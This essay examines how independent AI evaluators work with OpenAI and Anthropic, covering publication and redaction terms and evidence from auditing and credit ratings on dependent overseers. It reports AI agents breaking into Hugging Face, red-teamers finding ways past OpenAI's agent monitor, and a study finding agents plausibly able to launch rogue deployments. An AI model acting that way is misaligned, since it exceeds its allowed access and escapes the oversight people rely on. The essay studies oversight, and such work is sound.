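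2. **Technical safe harbour.** The company would promise not to suspend their accounts for such research. To keep out impostors, it could let universities or other trusted bodies vouch for researchers in advance, or at least give suspended researchers reasons and a fair appeal.

The second promise, not to suspend researchers' accounts, is harder for a company to make. Lawsuits are slow and rare, so a company gives up little by promising not to sue. But companies suspend accounts every day to stop misuse, and anyone trying to build a weapon could claim to be doing research. Letting outsiders vouch for researchers would deal with much of this objection, though the company would have to give up some control over who counts as a researcher.

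Companies have moved further on the legal part. OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to cover some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though Longpre and colleagues still found its scope ambiguous. A year later, researchers working on flaw reporting at Stanford's CRFM were still calling on companies to adopt legal safe harbours. The new programmes for embedded evaluators don't fill this gap, because they give more access to a few organisations the companies selected and do little for independent researchers whom no company would choose.

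### Staff moves, equity and friendships

AI evaluators have begun to adopt conflict of interest rules. GAO also has such rules for its auditors, but AI evaluators have far fewer people to draw on. The field has a few dozen organisations, according to Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI companies.

METR has disclosed more about its ties to AI companies than most evaluators have. In one evaluation, it reported that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted some AI company staff, and that some of the people directly involved in the evaluation had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR has since set up a conflict of interest policy under which it weighs the skills a project requires against the potential for bias. Apollo has a stricter policy on money, which bars anyone with a financial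 interest in an organisation from working on Apollo's evaluations of it. This should exclude former employees who still own shares in the company, which matters because early employees' shares in AI companies can be worth a fortune.

Personal relationships are harder to regulate than shareholdings. Evaluators can sell their shares in a company, but they can't be expected to give up a spouse or a housemate, and they may not notice when they have given a friend's team the benefit of the doubt. A disclosure like METR's alerts readers to such relationships but doesn't identify the people involved or their part in the work. Naming them would reduce their privacy but help readers judge the risk of bias.

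People who have worked at an AI company may also be biased against it. OpenAI could fairly raise Kokotajlo's background if it disliked Apollo's report, just as a sceptical reader could worry about an evaluator staffed by OpenAI's friends, but neither objection would show that the report is wrong.

A rule against hiring anyone with such a history would exclude many people who know how to do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Recusal is the usual compromise, and it works best in a large organisation. GAO can replace a conflicted auditor with one of thousands of colleagues. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and six of them are already inside Anthropic.

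## Who decides what an AI evaluator may publish?

The six METR employees inside Anthropic can publish what they find without the company's approval, subject to some redactions. Few AI evaluators have had that right. Under most earlier arrangements, a company could legally stop an evaluator from publishing anything learned through confidential access, and under some it still can.

### From silence to approval

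METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, where it ran informal tests on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Some people mistook these tests for audits. METR later explained that it had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI did not let the testers train GPT-4 further to bring out hidden abilities, or try the version that OpenAI eventually released.

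A contract can also prevent an evaluator from disclosing who funded a test. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute, released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for measuring AI models. OpenAI had funded the work and could see much of the problem set, but its contract barred Epoch from disclosing this until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model that December, with a record score on FrontierMath. The clause covered Epoch's funding rather than its findings, but for about six weeks readers had no way of knowing that the test was funded by a company whose models it measured. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, wrote on the forum LessWrong in January 2025 that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems about OpenAI's involvement.

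By 2025 evaluators were regularly publishing reports on OpenAI's models, but OpenAI first reviewed and approved them for confidentiality and factual accuracy. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes this process and names METR's report on GPT-5 as one that went through it.

OpenAI also printed excerpts from its contracts. One lets an evaluator publish research based on its work if the use isn't commercial, the text reveals no confidential information without OpenAI's written permission, and OpenAI has approved it in writing. The excerpts define confidential information broadly enough to include unreleased models and their outputs, the evaluator's own work product, and the terms of the contract. An evaluator who signed all these terms would need OpenAI's consent even to tell readers how much control OpenAI had over the report.

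Some of these restrictions expire. A model no longer counts as non-public once OpenAI releases it, and under one excerpt, most information is no longer restricted after two years unless it is a trade secret. But a warning about a model is most useful before its release, when OpenAI's control is strongest.

In June 2026, METR (2026) described how such an arrangement worked in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential material, and it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI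 presumably approved that warning too, which counts in its favour. Still, it is odd to have a communications team check for trade secrets, and an evaluator could reasonably want such an understanding in writing.

### The autumn 2026 negotiations

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

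Anthropic replied that this did not accurately characterise all of its discussions, which leaves open whether it was accurate for some of them. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

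Reuters' sources were anonymous, and people close to a negotiation may have an interest in how the public sees it. But the companies' replies are compatible with much of what the sources said. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. The meaning of OpenAI's answer depends on what it counts as confidential. If it used the definition in its 2025 contracts, which covers the evaluator's own work product, a right to redact confidential information would be nearly as strong as a right to approve the report.

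### The companies' case for control

The companies' main worry was that evaluators might take secrets to rivals. This is a realistic concern, since METR now has staff inside Anthropic and an agreement to examine OpenAI's largest training run. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. But employees are unlikely to speak frankly in front of a colleague sent to watch, and so few people are qualified to evaluate that it would be hard to limit each of them to one company at a time.

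METR tries to deal with the problem by separating its own staff. It explained in February 2026 that only staff evaluating an unreleased model can see the model's output, and that they refer to the model by an animal codename even inside METR. It also has a policy that staff should not comment on AI companies based on non-public information. The separation goes further at Anthropic, where even METR researchers who collaborate with the company on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work, according to Clubic, a French technology site.

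Companies also have reason to fear attackers. In October 2026 one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, finished a three-week attempt to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities, and a full description of an unrepaired one would show readers how to evade the monitor. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

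METR itself considers it "very reasonable" for a company to check a report for accidental disclosures. Without this check, companies would probably share less, and evaluators would have less to report.

All of this supports a right to redact much better than a right to approve. OpenAI could keep an unrepaired weakness in its monitor secret by cutting the paragraph that describes it, without needing any power over a conclusion that its monitoring is weak. Anthropic separately argues for approving new evaluators' reports because it doesn't yet know whether they can keep a secret or have the skill to do the work. That is a fair reason to read a draft before publication and to give them less sensitive material at first, but a weaker reason to have the power to stop the report.

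Deciding what to publish is hard when the same fact is both the secret and the risk, as with a new design that makes a model harder to monitor. Redacting that fact might leave readers with a conclusion they cannot judge. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, a public benefit corporation, told Reuters that evaluators have privileged access but "know that it comes at a cost".

### Anthropic's three tiers

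On 15 October 2026, the same week Reuters reported on the negotiations, Anthropic announced METR's access and a three-tier system for its evaluators. The table combines Clubic's account with a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

| Tier | Evaluator | Needs approval to publish? | What Anthropic may redact | May the evaluator dispute redactions publicly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: narrow investigations | SecureBio | Yes | Potentially anything, because it can withhold approval | No such right reported |
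| Second: more information | None named | No | Narrow categories, fixed in advance | Yes |
| Third: employee-like access | METR | No | The same narrow categories | Yes, without revealing what they cover |

Neither account gives a tier for Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic is paying. Anthropic said its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. It was also in talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

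Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the level of risk, incidents or the company's practices. News reports differ on what Anthropic may redact. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as grounds for redaction. NDTV and Clubic describe much the same material as off limits to METR from the start. Both accounts could be right, because an evaluator who spends months in an office may hear about things it is not supposed to see, and Anthropic would want those kept out of the report.

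If that list is complete, Anthropic has modest power over METR's text. A dispute seems most likely over architecture. According to Clubic, Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but when the stakes justify it, it will generally try to share architectural details after an internal review.

Readers cannot see what Anthropic removed, so they cannot tell who is right when METR disputes a redaction. But METR's right to dispute redactions gives Anthropic a reason to be careful, since METR can embarrass it by announcing that it had removed too much. Anthropic takes no comparable risk with SecureBio, which needs approval for its whole report and so presumably for any complaint about the report.

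Anthropic, the company under review, decides when an evaluator has earned the right to publish freely, and SecureBio has to write at least one more report before it learns whether it has. Anthropic can defend the tiers as a way of building trust, since METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in the year before it got employee-like access, while SecureBio has so far published one pilot review.

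### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI negotiated separate terms with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and announced them on 16 November 2026. Boise State Public Radio reported that the evaluators are generally allowed to publish after OpenAI has redacted confidential information. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists protocols on resolving disputes and on "responsible disclosure periods", a term that usually means time for a company to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it.

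Apollo has described its terms in the most detail, and thezvi quoted them at length. Apollo will write two reports. One will cover whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the safeguards on them. The other will cover whether models do so in tests or in use inside OpenAI, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Each report will describe Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess.

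OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. These terms protect Apollo's ability to state its conclusions more than its ability to publish the evidence for them. Infobae noted that limits on the supporting evidence could make it difficult for others to check how Apollo reached its conclusions.

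The strictest rule concerns conversations with OpenAI's staff. Apollo can't publish information based on these conversations unless OpenAI confirms it in an official statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Such a rule has respectable reasons behind it. Employees can be wrong about matters outside their own jobs, repeat rumours or hold grudges. OpenAI can also be held to a formal statement later, whereas it can dismiss a remark by an unnamed engineer. But the company has the least reason to confirm a story when it is true and damaging. The terms that thezvi quoted include a promise not to make redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable, but no similar promise about attestations.

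Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and regards it as an essential part of the agreement. Epoch lacked this right over FrontierMath. Meta-transparency also lets readers see how far Apollo compromised. In late September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later Apollo accepted much less, though it candidly called the result a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations.

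The other three organisations can publish less, or have made fewer of their terms known:

- **METR** can publish after OpenAI's redactions. It receives no fee, although it may accept computing credits.
- **Transluce** is also unpaid. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promised independent insights to the public as well as the company, but according to thezvi it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders have no other way to learn about those models.
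- **Goodfire**, which OpenAI pays, will publish only some of what it learns.

OpenAI said that its safety and security committee, which oversees these matters for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, will have access to full reports and can speak directly to the evaluators, Infobae reported. A redacted finding would therefore still reach people outside management and could lead to a change. But the committee belongs to the organisation under review, whereas GAO can take a secret finding to Congress, which is separate from the agency concerned.

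### Objections from former OpenAI researchers

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October all objected to the November terms. They had been closely involved with the outside investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to thezvi, they argued that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

Mikita Balesni recalled that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all, when Sam Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the break-in, wrote on X that embedded auditing will work only if auditors get an employee's access "as opposed to being hired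 to do a specific job". He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI wanted to retract it quietly.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) added that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams. The magazine also objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each evaluator. Mother Jones disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

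Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote on X that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". A spokesperson told Boise State Public Radio that there is a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things evaluators learn informally. This addresses some of the complaints about interviews but not Korbak's main point. An employee who notices something worrying can usually follow it up, while an evaluator with a fixed question needs the company's agreement to ask another.

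People a company has just fired are not neutral judges of it, but this dispute is less about facts than about whether the terms fulfil Altman's promise, and readers can compare the two themselves. The terms clearly fall short. They may still be better than anything OpenAI had previously offered, since the June 2026 arrangement would have let OpenAI block METR's conclusions outright.

### One finding under each set of terms

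Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that the company switched off a safety monitor for two weeks during a training run because the monitor was slowing the work, and that a senior manager approved this. The story is true, and the company would prefer to keep it secret. The table gives the most likely result under each set of terms, assuming the company uses the powers it has.

| Terms | What the public would read |
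|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts of 2025 | Nothing about the monitor, because OpenAI withholds approval |
| Anthropic, first tier | Nothing about the monitor, because Anthropic withholds approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | The finding, if the evaluator's narrower access had let it meet the engineer |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | The finding, perhaps with some details redacted and a note disputing the redactions |
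| OpenAI and Apollo, with confirmation in the company's records | The finding, perhaps without the records that prove it |
| OpenAI and Apollo, without confirmation | That OpenAI declined to attest to something, and how this limits Apollo's conclusions |
| OpenAI and METR | Probably much the same as for Apollo, if the rule on attestation applies to every evaluator |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Probably nothing, if the model was for internal use only |
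| OpenAI and Goodfire | Probably nothing, since the finding lies outside its work on the insides of models |

METR could publish the story at Anthropic because Anthropic has no veto over what METR publishes about the company's practices. But if the manager had consulted the company's lawyers before approving the shutdown, Anthropic could treat that part as privileged. Readers would then learn that the monitor was off, but not who had agreed to it or why. METR might also choose to leave out details to protect the engineer.

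Apollo would have to look for proof, most obviously in the monitor's logs, which would show a two-week gap. But Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, so if the gap fell in a different training run, it might have no right to see the logs. It would then have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, a careful reader of Apollo's report would know that something was missing, but not whether the omission concerned a trivial misunderstanding or a monitor that somebody had turned off.

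Asking for an attestation also puts the engineer at risk. To get one, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard, and OpenAI may be able to guess the source because it selected the employees Apollo may talk to freely. An engineer who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over sensitive information might decide not to mention the monitor. Apollo's report would then contain no refusal to disclose, because Apollo would not have known to ask about the monitor.

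## Does dependence distort reports in other fields?

The engineer who decides not to mention the monitor has weighed the benefit of speaking up against the risk of losing a job. An evaluator that depends on a company for access may similarly weigh the benefit of reporting its findings against the risk of losing that access. Researchers have studied other dependent overseers for decades, mostly in accounting, finance and pollution control, where they can sometimes compare an overseer's report with the truth.

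### Silence without a threat

Suppose an evaluator has found a problem. Publishing it would bring some benefit, such as a safer model or a better reputation, but the company might respond by ending the evaluator's access. An evaluator that cares about nothing else will publish if

benefit of publishing > chance of losing access × value of access.

Suppose publishing a finding is worth 10 to the evaluator and keeping its access is worth 100. If the evaluator sees a 5% risk of losing access, its expected loss is 5, so it publishes. At a 20% risk, the expected loss is 20, so it keeps quiet. In both cases, the evaluator acts on its own guess about how the company would react. The company has not threatened anyone and may not mind the finding.

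Better access gives an evaluator more reason to stay silent. An evaluator whose access is worth 100 stops publishing once the risk of losing it passes 10%, while one whose access is worth 200 stops at 5%. An embedded evaluator therefore has a stronger incentive to withhold findings than one that tests a model from outside, although it will probably also discover more.

An evaluator can gain more by softening a finding than by hiding it. Suppose the blunt version brings 10 units of benefit and a 20% risk of losing 100, while a milder version brings 6 units and a 2% risk of the same loss. The expected value is then 10 − 20 = −10 for the blunt version, 6 − 2 = 4 for the mild one, and 0 for silence. An evaluator that reasons this way would publish the mild version, and readers would have little reason to suspect that the first draft was harsher.

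Many evaluators care about honesty for its own sake, which is equivalent to their getting a very large benefit from publishing. Arithmetic can't show how many do, or how much pressure their honesty would withstand.

### What a clean report is worth

Withheld findings also reduce the value of reports that find nothing wrong. Suppose evaluators test 1,000 models once each, and 20% of the models have a serious problem. The evaluators detect 80% of these problems and never raise a false alarm. These figures are hypothetical.

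| | Evaluators report every discovery | Evaluators withhold half |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a serious problem | 200 | 200 |
| Problems discovered | 160 | 160 |
| Problems reported | 160 | 80 |
| Clean reports on models with a problem | 40 | 120 |
| Clean reports on sound models | 800 | 800 |
| Chance of a problem after a clean report | 40 ÷ 840, about 5% | 120 ÷ 920, about 13% |

Before reading a report, a reader should think there is a 20% chance of a serious problem. A clean report lowers this to about 5% if the evaluators are honest, but only to about 13% if they withhold half of what they find. If they withhold everything, a clean report leaves the chance at 20%.

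Even if the evaluators found all 200 problems, withholding half of them would leave the chance at 100 ÷ 900, or about 11%. Withholding also hurts honest evaluators, because a reader who knows that some evaluators withhold findings, but not which ones, has to discount every clean report.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that dependence distorts reports comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants the trial covered each chose and paid a private audit firm. The rules looked fairly strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years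 in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and lasted two years. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid auditors from a central pool. The flat fee was 45,000 rupees in the first year, while plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
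3. They sent staff from independent engineering colleges to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the trial, the researchers also sent the engineers to some of these plants, so they could compare auditors' readings with independent ones under both systems.

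Under the old system, auditors often reported false readings. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. 
Just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, were 73% of the auditors' particulate readings, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

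The new system reduced these false readings by about 80%. The plants also cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut it most. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at plants that had not hired them than at plants that had. Differences in honesty between firms therefore can't explain the improvement.

The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from ending the auditors' dependence on the plants, because it also nearly doubled their pay and introduced checks on their work. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors began to earn a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But the researchers did not randomise that change separately.

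Some auditors may also not have known the true readings. A plant that only wants a certificate has no reason to pay for a real inspection, and the usual price of an audit was below the cost of taking the readings. Duflo and colleagues therefore concluded that auditors often hadn't taken them all. By DeAngelo's definition of audit quality, these auditors failed both to discover the pollution and to report it.

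The trial is a good reason to worry when an AI company chooses its evaluator and can drop it later, and it is the main experimental support for random assignment and pooled payment as remedies. But the effect would probably not be the same size among AI evaluators. Duflo and colleagues warned that their results might not apply to other sectors, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators invent readings. The repeat visits would also be hard to copy. An engineer with a right of entry can remeasure a chimney, but a second evaluator needs the company's agreement to test an unreleased model. Much of an AI evaluator's report also consists of judgments, such as whether a company's monitoring is adequate, that can't be checked against a correct reading.

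### Who pays for a bond rating?

Several things besides payment changed in Gujarat, so the history of bond ratings comes closer to showing what payment does by itself. The credit rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Both used to charge the investors who read their ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For about four years, issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P for ratings of the same bonds.

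Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, which Jiang and colleagues estimated would lower an issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

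The effect is modest and needn't involve dishonesty. Ratings require judgment, and an analyst could produce a rise of that size by giving paying clients the benefit of the doubt on close calls.

A higher rating may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reported that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely in predicting default, compared with agencies paid by investors. On this reading, S&P's earlier ratings had been too harsh, and the new ones contained more information. Both findings can be right, because an agency could learn more about every bond once issuers were paying and still rate its most valuable clients a little too generously.

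AI evaluators' access may have the same mixed effect. A company that trusts an evaluator will show it more, so the evaluator's report could be both friendlier and better informed than an outsider's. The most independent report would then not necessarily be the most accurate.

Having investors pay for credit ratings instead of issuers doesn't remove the conflict of interest either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) described preliminary evidence that these ratings lean towards the client's investment position, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. An AI evaluator's donors could have a similar influence, although an AI company would have a strong reason to check an alarming report about itself.

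### Stock analysts and access to managers

Stock analysts are a closer match for an evaluator like METR, which takes no fees from AI companies but needs them to give it access. Analysts work for brokerage firms and publish forecasts of companies' earnings. The companies don't pay the analysts, but company managers can help an analyst by sharing information or hurt one by refusing to talk.

Until October 2000, managers of US companies could legally tell favoured analysts things they had not told the public. Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, examined forecasts from 1983 to June 2000, including annual earnings forecasts by 7,871 analysts. They looked for a pattern that suits managers. The analyst's first forecast is too high, which supports the share price. The last one, made just before the company announces its earnings,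 is no higher than the actual figure, so the company can meet or beat expectations.

The more often analysts followed this pattern, the more accurate their final forecasts were compared with their rivals', as one would expect if managers were rewarding them with information. An increase of one standard deviation in how often they followed it was associated with a gain of about 3 points on a 100-point accuracy ranking. A similar increase in experience with the company was associated with a gain of only 0.4 points.

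These analysts' employers were also less likely to fire them. The effect was small, about 1 percentage point against an average firing rate of 15% a year. It was nearer 1.5 points for analysts covering companies that had unpredictable earnings and whose managers were selling a lot of their own shares, which is when analysts most need help and managers most want a flattering forecast. The results were similar at brokerages with no investment banking business, so they can't all be due to analysts courting companies for their employers' bankers.

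Ke and Yu inferred better access from better forecasts, without observing any private conversations. They also had no record of who was fired, so they counted as fired any analyst who disappeared from the database or moved from a large brokerage to a small one. Some of these analysts may have left for better jobs.

Mayew observed access more directly in *Evidence of management discrimination among analysts during earnings conference calls* (2008), using transcripts of calls on which managers can choose which analysts ask questions. The calls took place after the US had banned selective disclosure. Analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to ask a question, and analysts who downgraded a company lost access compared with others. Analysts who like a company may be keener to speak, but this explains the drop after a downgrade less well.

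A later study, *Casting Conference Calls*, gives another reason to doubt the innocent explanation. Companies that called disproportionately on optimistic analysts later had more disappointing earnings and had to correct their accounts more often. The pattern was similar in Britain, Canada, France and Japan. *Playing Favorites*, an earlier version of the study, gives the example of Sealed Air, which let only a select few of the eleven analysts who covered it take part in its April 2007 call.

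These studies support the idea that an overseer can fear losing access even if the company never threatens to withdraw it. They also suggest that this fear is often justified, since managers favoured friendly analysts even after a law banned the most valuable private disclosures. AI companies face no similar law against telling one evaluator more than another.

An AI evaluator may have more at stake than an analyst did. The average analyst in Ke and Yu's annual data covered about 14 companies, so one who fell out with a company still had about 13 others to cover. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so an evaluator shut out of one loses a large part of its subject. Analysts' forecasts can also be checked against the earnings the company soon publishes, while many evaluators' conclusions will never be tested that way.

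But brokerages had commercial reasons to prefer analysts whom managers liked. METR's donors may well admire it for annoying a company, which would give METR more reason to publish than an analyst had.

### Accountants and the argument from reputation

Research on financial auditors gives some grounds for optimism. Companies may also buy consulting from the firms that audit their accounts. If this money made auditors lenient, those who earned more from a client would be less willing to issue a going-concern opinion, a formal warning that the client may not stay in business. This is one of the least welcome findings for a client because it can scare off lenders and customers.

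DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between going-concern opinions and consulting fees, audit fees or total fees. The result for consulting fees held up when they changed the statistical method. *Audit fees, nonaudit fees, and auditor reporting on stressed companies* also found no effect of consulting fees among manufacturers in financial trouble. It did find that higher audit fees went with more going-concern opinions, perhaps because shaky companies take more work to audit.

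These studies may have missed a loss of independence. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* raised the possibility that the usual measures of audit quality lack the statistical power to detect one. Going-concern opinions may also miss smaller concessions, because issuing one is a drastic yes-or-no decision. An auditor who would never suppress such an opinion might still accept a client's generous valuation of a warehouse, and the small rises in S&P's ratings suggest that this milder leniency is the kind to expect.

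If the null results are right, the usual explanation is that auditors fear lawsuits and losing their reputation. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* describes the same argument for rating agencies, that an agency's business depends so heavily on investors' trust that no single fee should be worth risking it. The study also cites evidence against this argument, including the work by Jiang and colleagues.

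Suppose that in the earlier example the evaluator's reputation is also worth 100, and that it will lose all of this if anyone learns that it withheld the finding. With a 20% risk of losing access, publishing has an expected loss of 20 and a benefit of 10, for a net loss of 10. If the chance of exposure is above 10%, the expected loss from silence is greater than that, so the evaluator should still publish.

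Concern for their reputation seems to have kept accountants honest, but this protection works best when the truth is likely to come out. When a company collapses months after a clean audit, investors ask what the auditor knew. An AI evaluator that said nothing about a flaw in a widely used model might be caught in the same way. Secrecy weakens the protection because exposure is much less likely if the model never leaves the company, or if confidentiality terms prevent anyone else from describing the flaw.

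Who the overseer needs to impress also matters. Duflo and colleagues pointed out that an auditor in Gujarat could profit from a reputation for leniency, because the plants hired the auditors. METR probably gains more from being known as candid, since its donors and readers value that. A firm that depends on AI companies for most of its income could benefit more from being known as easy to work with.

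### Bank examiners and the Beim report

Unlike METR at Anthropic, bank examiners have legal powers and can't lose their access by annoying the bank. If overseers kept quiet only because they feared losing access, bank examiners should be among the most outspoken.

In 2009, after the financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Bill Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what its supervisors had missed, as Beim (2014) later told the Senate. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), Beim's report found that a number of people believed supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference", and as a result had been less aggressive in looking for problems and less forceful in following them up. One supervisor spoke of regulatory capture, in which an industry wins over the officials who are supposed to police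 it: "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

Beim said that senior officers at the New York Fed asked him to remove this quotation. He recalled that they "didn't give an argument" and were embarrassed, and he refused. If his account is right, they asked him to soften the report without claiming that anything in it was wrong.

The Beim report is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial because it relied on what people at the New York Fed believed, without an independent measure of the problems that examiners had overlooked. But the New York Fed had commissioned the study, and its staff had little to gain from making their own institution look timid. The problem may also have lasted. At a 2014 U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 113-570*), a senator cited reports from former employees that suggested it was "back to business as usual". These were allegations that the hearing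 was meant to examine.

Examiners can defer to a bank in this way without fearing that they will lose access. An examiner who works among bankers every day may come to share their view of which risks are normal, and may not want to spoil a meeting with people whose help they will need the next day. The Beim report also blamed the New York Fed's own culture, which it found too risk-averse to respond quickly to new problems. A junior examiner might have worried more about upsetting a cautious boss than about upsetting the bank.

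METR's six staff at Anthropic work under similar conditions, among colleagues who often share their interests and sometimes their friends. A law that stopped Anthropic from sending them away would make it safer for them to write a harsh report, but it would not keep them from growing too sympathetic to write one. Unlike bank examiners, whose findings mostly stay confidential, METR can publish its conclusions, so outsiders have at least some chance of noticing if its judgments become too lenient.

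## Have AI evaluators held back findings?

METR has twice explained how its relationships with AI companies affected what it published. In May 2026 it admitted leaving out some unflattering claims, and in August it admitted worrying that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Readers know about the problem only because METR disclosed it, but they mostly have to trust its claim that its conclusions still hold.

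### The May 2026 report on four companies

In February and March 2026, METR studied whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model produces as it reasons), and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

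METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the public result, concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against efforts to stop them.

None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could leave the project silently until it approved some of its non-public information for publication, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. This option also gave each company some leverage while it decided what METR could disclose, because METR could lose part of its study without being able to explain why.

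The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a decision it called "a subjective judgment call". It acknowledged that companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it had not marked the removals.

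METR also said that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the project, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions along the way. It set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. METR stood by its claims and conclusions "even in light of these considerations".

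### Which of these choices were self-censorship?

An overseer self-censors only when it is free to report a finding but drops or softens it out of fear. Some of METR's choices fit this definition better than others.

The silent exit is a poor example of holding back findings, because METR promised its silence before it had found anything. If a company had left, METR would have kept that promise by not disclosing the departure. But METR itself offered the promise, partly to stay on good terms with the companies, so they aren't solely to blame for it.

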